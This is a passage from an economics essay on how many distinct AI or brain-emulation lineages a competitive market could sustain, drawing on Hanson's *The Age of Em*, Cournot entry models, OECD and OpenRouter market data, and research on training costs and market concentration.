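On the same numbers, B would get only limited work, because its first answer provides most of the benefit. A careful buyer might give B one question in eleven and A the rest. If A's owner assigns roles that lower the correlation between A's copies to 0.44, and the correlation with B stays at 0.40, unlimited copies of B would reduce the remaining error only from 0.44 to about 0.435, even with the best weights. These figures come from small models and one kind of question, so they give at best a rough idea of what a current model could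 charge.

Suppose a firm loses $100 on a typical decision when it relies on one copy of A. Eleven copies of A would reduce the loss to $71, and replacing one of them with B would reduce it to $61. The firm would pay up to about $10 for B's answer, which could be far more than the cost of running B. But B could charge that much only if nobody else offered an answer as good and as different. *Which Models Work Well Together?* (2026) describes how to find models like B by testing which ones fail on different questions. Teams chosen partly on that basis beat teams chosen for ability alone.

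A's own developer could compete with B. In Kim and colleagues' analysis, two models from the same company gave the same wrong answer only about 2 to 7 percentage points more often than otherwise similar models from different companies. A developer that trained two models separately could therefore sell a customer both the first and second opinions.

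## How many lineages a competitive market would hold

A buyer who wants a second opinion needs two or perhaps three lineages. Robin Hanson forecasts that an economy of brain emulations would have about a thousand, far fewer than the billions of separate minds at work today.

### Hanson's thousand clans

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson expects most wages to go to the 1,000 most productive clans, each widely known by a single name, such as "John". If a trillion ems were at work, the average one of these clans would have hundreds of millions of members. Because an employer can copy the best worker instead of hiring the next best, the humans they were copied from would be about as exceptional as today's billionaires, heads of state and Olympic gold medalists. In MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), he said that most ems would be copies of "the best few hundred humans". The two figures could both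 be right if a few hundred of the thousand clans were much larger than the others.

Neither figure is a measurement. Hanson chose some of the book's numbers because they seemed most likely and others because they were simple to work with, and he may have chosen a round thousand for simplicity.

Hanson thinks a thousand clans would be enough for fierce competition. Once engineers have scanned 1,000 people whose ems compete for jobs, and have found 1,000 useful small adjustments to em minds, he expects almost all wages to fall to within about a factor of four of the cost of running an em. A clan could then do most of the work in an occupation but still couldn't charge much for it, because other clans would be nearly as good.

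An occupation might have only one clan if firms train at the natural efficient scale from Hanson's Overcoming Bias post and fill each range of tasks with copies of one em. One clan can train different forks for different ranges, so there could be fewer clans than ranges, and a thousand clans could fill many thousands of narrow jobs.

Hanson expects em firms to be larger than today's, with narrower jobs, larger market shares and lower markups, but still to employ many clans. Team members would tend to be alike in traits such as age but differ in how they think and where they get their information, which would help if copies of one mind make the same mistakes. An employer that needed thousands of similar teams would create and retire each team as a unit, so it could use the best mix of clans in every team. Firms would also avoid relying on one clan, to limit nepotism, and might have to stop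 groups of clans from forming coalitions to control them.

Hanson expects the leading clans to know each other very well and to discriminate against less common ones. A manager who has worked with fifty copies of John knows what to expect from the next, so an em from an unknown clan might have to be noticeably better to get the job.

### How far ability carries over

In the MIT interview, Hanson argued that ems would be so similar to people that they would be close substitutes, so if they were much better at some jobs, they would probably be better at most. The same reasoning could apply to one clan competing with another, depending on how well ability at one task predicts ability at others. If the correlation is 1, the same clan is best at everything, but if it is 0, knowing which clan is best at one task doesn't help predict which is best at another.

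The number of minds to choose from also matters. Suppose ability at each task follows a bell curve, and abilities at two tasks have a correlation of 0.5. The table shows the chance that the mind that is best at one task is also best at the other.

| Minds to choose from | Chance that one mind is best at both |
|---|---|
| 2 | 67% |
| 1,000 | about 5% |
| 8 billion | about 0.02% |

With two minds and a correlation of *r*, the chance is exactly ½ + arcsin(*r*)/π. The other two figures are approximations. The best of eight billion people at one task would be about 6.4 standard deviations above average. The same person would typically be only half as far above average at the other task, where more than five million people would be better.

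If employers can choose from all of humanity, the market can hold many clans even when talent is fairly general. But if only a few organizations can afford to train a leading AI model, the same model is much more likely to be best at several tasks. Job training complicates both cases, because employers may prefer a mind that already knows the job to a slightly more talented one that doesn't.

### Three lineages and four tasks

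Suppose there are three lineages, A, B and C, and four tasks. The table shows how many dollars of value each lineage adds per hour on one machine, after paying for the machine. In the first version, ability is strongly correlated across tasks, so A is always best and C always worst. The second version uses the same three dollar values for each task but shuffles them among the lineages.

| Task | A, strong correlation | B, strong | C, strong | A, weak correlation | B, weak | C, weak |
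|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 10 | 8 | 6 | 10 | 6 | 8 |
| Design | 9 | 8 | 5 | 5 | 9 | 8 |
| Law | 10 | 7 | 6 | 7 | 10 | 6 |
| Translation | 9 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 7 | 9 |
| One hour of each | 38 | 31 | 24 | 30 | 32 | 31 |

With strong correlation, A does everything and produces $38 from an hour of each task. B can still be useful to buyers if somebody has already trained it, because they could use B instead, which limits what A's owner can charge. For example, A's owner can charge at most $3 an hour more for legal work than B's owner does. But nobody would train B to sell its work, however large the market became.

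With weak correlation, the best single lineage is B, which produces $32. Adding A raises the total to $37, because A takes over code and translation. Adding C raises it to $38, because C is slightly better than A at translation. Together, the three lineages produce as much as A did alone in the first version.

Whether anyone trains the second and third lineages depends on how much work there is. Suppose training a lineage costs $3 million, and each task needs the same number of machine-hours. If B is already available, A's owner can charge up to $4 an hour for being better at code and $1 for being better at translation. If A and B are both available, C's owner can charge only $1 an hour, and only for translation.

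| Hours of work per task | What A could earn beside B | What C could earn beside A and B | Lineages worth training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 million | $2.5 million | $0.5 million | 1 |
| 1 million | $5 million | $1 million | 2 |
| 4 million | $20 million | $4 million | 3 |

A larger market therefore supports more lineages if they are good at different things. Under the make-or-buy rule, C would lose its place if A's owner could teach A to translate as well as C for less than C's markup. Even then, C might keep some work if buyers wanted it to check A's answers.

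### Training costs and the size of the market

The owners of A and C can charge a markup because no other lineage matches A's or C's skills. But if two lineages are equally good at everything and compete only on price, the markup falls to zero and neither owner recovers the cost of training. An owner who expects this won't train the second lineage.

Competition is milder if suppliers have to commit in advance to a certain amount of compute. In the standard economic model of this case, named after Antoine Augustin Cournot, *n* equal suppliers share a market in which buyers spend a fixed sum *S* a year. Each supplier earns *S*/*n*² after paying its running costs. If each also has to spend *F* a year on training, the market can support

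*n* = √(*S*/*F*)

suppliers. A market of $100 billion a year supports ten suppliers if training costs each of them $1 billion, and five if it costs $4 billion. If the market then grows to $400 billion, it can support ten again.

According to *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024), spending on compute for the most advanced AI systems had grown about threefold a year, so a market of fixed size could support fewer and fewer developers. But the market was growing too, and Korinek and Vipra thought it unclear whether it would grow faster than spending.

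### Licensing, theft and imitation

Even when many lineages could cover their costs, buyers might all use the leading mind, A, if its owner lets them. If the owner licenses A cheaply, competitors have little reason to train anything else, and the market ends up with one lineage and many owners. If the owner charges too much or keeps A for private use, everyone else has to use the next best mind or train another.

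Hanson expects some ems to let anyone copy and run them. He thinks most would fear mind theft, because a stolen copy could be tortured or enslaved, the copy could reveal secrets, and the clan could lose what it spent on training. Easy theft could leave most employers running the same few minds and give clans less reason to pay for training new ones. Hanson thinks ems would have many ways to prevent theft.

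Imitation can instead increase the number of lineages, because distillation creates a new one, usually for much less than the original cost. Because it learned from the leader's answers, the new lineage may be a poor source of second opinions, but it can still compete on price.

*What If Everyone Was A Clone?* describes a hypothetical world in which biological humans reproduce by cloning. Each clan would learn over generations which schooling, diet and working habits suited its members, and would gradually move into the occupations it was best at. Outsiders who stole these methods wouldn't know which ones worked for other people, so the clan's knowledge would be hard to imitate. An em clan would have less of this protection, because a thief who copied both the em and its training methods would have the mind those methods suited.

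### Who competes in AI models

AI models offer a small-scale test of these ideas. OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026) reports that the number of organizations developing language models rose from 9 in January 2024 to 47 in April 2026. It also found that the number of developers offering the best available performance at some price rose from two to eight in three years, though developers typically stayed in this group for only a few months. The OECD still calls the market highly oligopolistic, meaning that a few firms dominate it.

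Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues studied OpenRouter, a service through which customers can use models from many developers, in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (2025). By December 2025 it had listed models from 85 developers. Of these, 75 released their weights for others to download and 10 kept them private, a number that had not changed since April.

*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) reports that the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which measures market concentration by summing the squares of firms' percentage market shares, fell from 4,558 to 2,086 over three years. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would give the same concentration, which rose from about 2.2 to 4.8.

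| Measure | Earlier | Later | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers of language models | 9 (January 2024) | 47 (April 2026) | OECD |
| Developers with the best performance at some price | 2 | 8 (three years later) | OECD |
| Developers on OpenRouter | 43 (start of 2025) | 85 (December 2025) | Demirer and colleagues |
| Equal firms that would give the same concentration | 2.2 | 4.8 (three years later) | Calculated from Du |

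These figures count developers. There may be fewer lineages than developers, because some developers on OpenRouter only fine-tune a model that somebody else released, although others have more than one lineage.

### Whether one model leads at everything

No developer led in every kind of work. Demirer and colleagues divided OpenRouter's traffic into twelve uses, such as programming, law and translation. In late 2025, Google's models were the most popular in just over half of them. Programmers had mostly preferred Anthropic's models until xAI released Grok Code Fast 1. Anthropic, Google and xAI each had the largest share of total use at some point during the year. The ten most popular models in December accounted for about 60 percent of use, and none of them existed in February.

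This looks like the weakly correlated version of the example, but test scores look more like the strongly correlated one. Demirer and colleagues found that models' scores on different kinds of test were highly correlated, so a model that did well at science usually did well at programming too. Price probably explains much of the difference. On an index where the best available model scored above 0.7, the models people used for programming averaged 0.51, and those they used for translation averaged 0.32. People using models for translation apparently had little use for the extra ability and chose cheaper models. A weaker lineage can therefore stay in the market by being cheaper.

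Test scores may also leave out things customers care about. Models with downloadable weights cost about 90 percent less than private ones with similar scores. The downloadable models' share of use on OpenRouter rose from about 25 percent in January 2025 to 45 percent in August, then fell back to 25 percent by December. Many customers were evidently willing to pay several times as much for a private model. Demirer and colleagues suggest some may have worried about privacy or customer support, or trusted the better-known brands more.

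OpenRouter may not be typical of the whole market. Nagle and Yue (2025) estimate in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* that it handles just under 1 percent of the total. Its customers are mostly app developers, and programming makes up nearly half of its recent use.

Models with downloadable weights are also close behind the leading models in ability. Goldstein and Salib's law review essay *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (2026) puts the gap at about six months. That estimate compares publicly available models, and companies can keep better ones to themselves. For example, OpenAI's agents found the Navier–Stokes proof with a model that customers couldn't use.

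### How many models a customer uses

Demirer and colleagues studied customers' habits using records from Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. The share of firms using more than one model in a given month rose from about 25 percent in mid-2023 to 50 percent in mid-2025, but most of these firms did more than 90 percent of their work with one model. Demirer and colleagues think the firms were mainly trying out alternatives, not giving different tasks to different models.

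This fits the estimate that a careful buyer would use a second lineage for only a small part of its work. The evidence is weak, though, because the only widely used models on Azure during that period came from OpenAI, so a firm that used several models might never have used one from a competing developer. Customers with a wider choice might divide their work more evenly.

### Whether the competition will last

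When Korinek and Vipra circulated a first draft of their paper in September 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of every competitor. By November 2024, 16 developers had models that surpassed the original GPT-4, and many observers thought the leading companies' prices barely covered their running costs.

They still saw reasons to expect concentration. One model can serve many industries, and adapting it to each costs much less than training it. Social media and other online platforms went through years of costly competition before a few survivors began to earn large profits. AI companies could follow the same pattern, especially if customers are slow to switch.

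The most worrying possibility Korinek and Vipra raise is a feedback loop in AI research. A developer with a better model can use it to build the next one faster. Unless further progress gets harder too quickly, the leader could keep moving ahead until no competitor's model is a useful substitute.

Goldstein and Salib argue that AI is not a natural monopoly (a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than two) because training costs are small compared with sales. Some observers had guessed that GPT-5 would cost $1 billion to train, while OpenAI expected more than $13 billion in revenue in 2025. But final training runs made up only about a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute spending in 2024, according to Denain and Wu. If a competitor also has to pay for the rest of that research, *F* is about ten times larger, and the square-root formula implies that the market can support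 only about a third as many developers.

Competitors may not have to repeat all the research. Goldstein and Salib point out that the cost of training a model to a given level has been halving about every eight months. Abilities also improve slowly as developers add compute, so a slightly weaker model can be much cheaper. GPT-4 cost over $100 million to train, while DeepSeek reported spending just over $5 million on a later, considerably better model. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that DeepSeek's figure leaves out earlier research, but argue that others can now reach the same level for about that price.

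They also doubt that having more users gives a developer a lasting advantage. Developers now improve models largely by having them solve problems that engineers designed, so conversations with users matter less. Customers also have different tastes, and someone may prefer Claude for code and ChatGPT for mathematics, and pay for both.

To show what competition might look like later, Goldstein and Salib imagine a $672 trillion world economy in 2045, in which four AI companies each take in $10 trillion a year but keep only 1 percent as profit. This market would not be a monopoly, even though it would have very few companies and possibly very few lineages.

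The six-month gap is the weak point in this optimistic view. It has been harmless partly because a six-month-old model could still do most of what customers wanted. If AI research speeds up, the same six months could mean a much larger difference in ability. Halving the cost of old abilities every eight months might then be too slow to keep followers in the market.

### Concentration among the firms that use AI

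The number of developers is a poor guide to how AI affects competition among their customers. *Will AI Intensify or Weaken Market Competition?* (Firooz, Leduc and Liu, 2026) studies this effect with an economic model fitted to American data. Firms in the model pay a fixed cost to adopt AI, so large firms adopt it first. As AI gets cheaper, these firms use more of it and take business from the rest. Eventually AI becomes cheap enough for smaller firms to adopt, and they win some of that business back.

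Concentration therefore rises at first and then falls. In the model, it peaks when about 15 percent of firms have adopted AI. Firooz and colleagues put current American adoption at about 18 percent, so they expect concentration to fall from now on. Average markups could still rise, because cheaper AI lowers the costs of the firms that use it.

The data partly support this. From 2010 to 2018, the largest firm's share of sales grew more in industries where job advertisements increasingly asked for AI skills. An increase of one standard deviation in such advertisements went with a gain of about 8 percentage points in that share. From 2019 to 2025 the relationship almost disappeared. That fits a model in which concentration stops rising, but the data don't yet show AI reducing it.

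If thousands of small firms catch up with their larger competitors by renting the same model, concentration among owners can also fall while concentration among lineages rises.

### What keeps today's developers apart

Today's AI models don't fill every role in the economy, so competition among them can't show how many lineages would remain if they did. People still do much of the work that depends on local knowledge or physical skill, and they supply some of the variety that a company might otherwise need a second lineage to provide. Doing all these jobs might require a wider range of abilities than current tests measure, which could create more openings for specialists. But general ability might matter most, in which case one lineage could take nearly all the jobs.

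Law and politics also keep some developers separate. Competition authorities in the United States, Britain and the European Union have examined AI partnerships and investments, and large technology companies are reportedly wary of buying AI firms outright. Nearly all leading models come from the United States or China, and the OECD warns that countries relying on foreign AI could face higher prices, interruptions or export controls. A government might therefore pay for a domestic lineage even if a foreign one were better at every task.

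Investors' money keeps other lineages going. Korinek and Vipra note that xAI had a model among the top three within 17 months of its founding, which suggests that enough money can bring a new company close to the leaders. They also argue that many investors in earlier digital platforms accepted losses in the hope of owning the eventual monopoly. If AI investors are making the same bet, the market may now contain more lineages than customers alone would pay for.

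The companies that supply compute also influence how many lineages survive. Nvidia had about 90 percent of the market for AI chips in 2023, and three companies had 74 percent of the cloud market. Some cloud companies also develop models or own shares in companies that do. If compute became scarce, they could reserve it for the lineages they profit from, and a competitor might disappear even though its model was better at some tasks.
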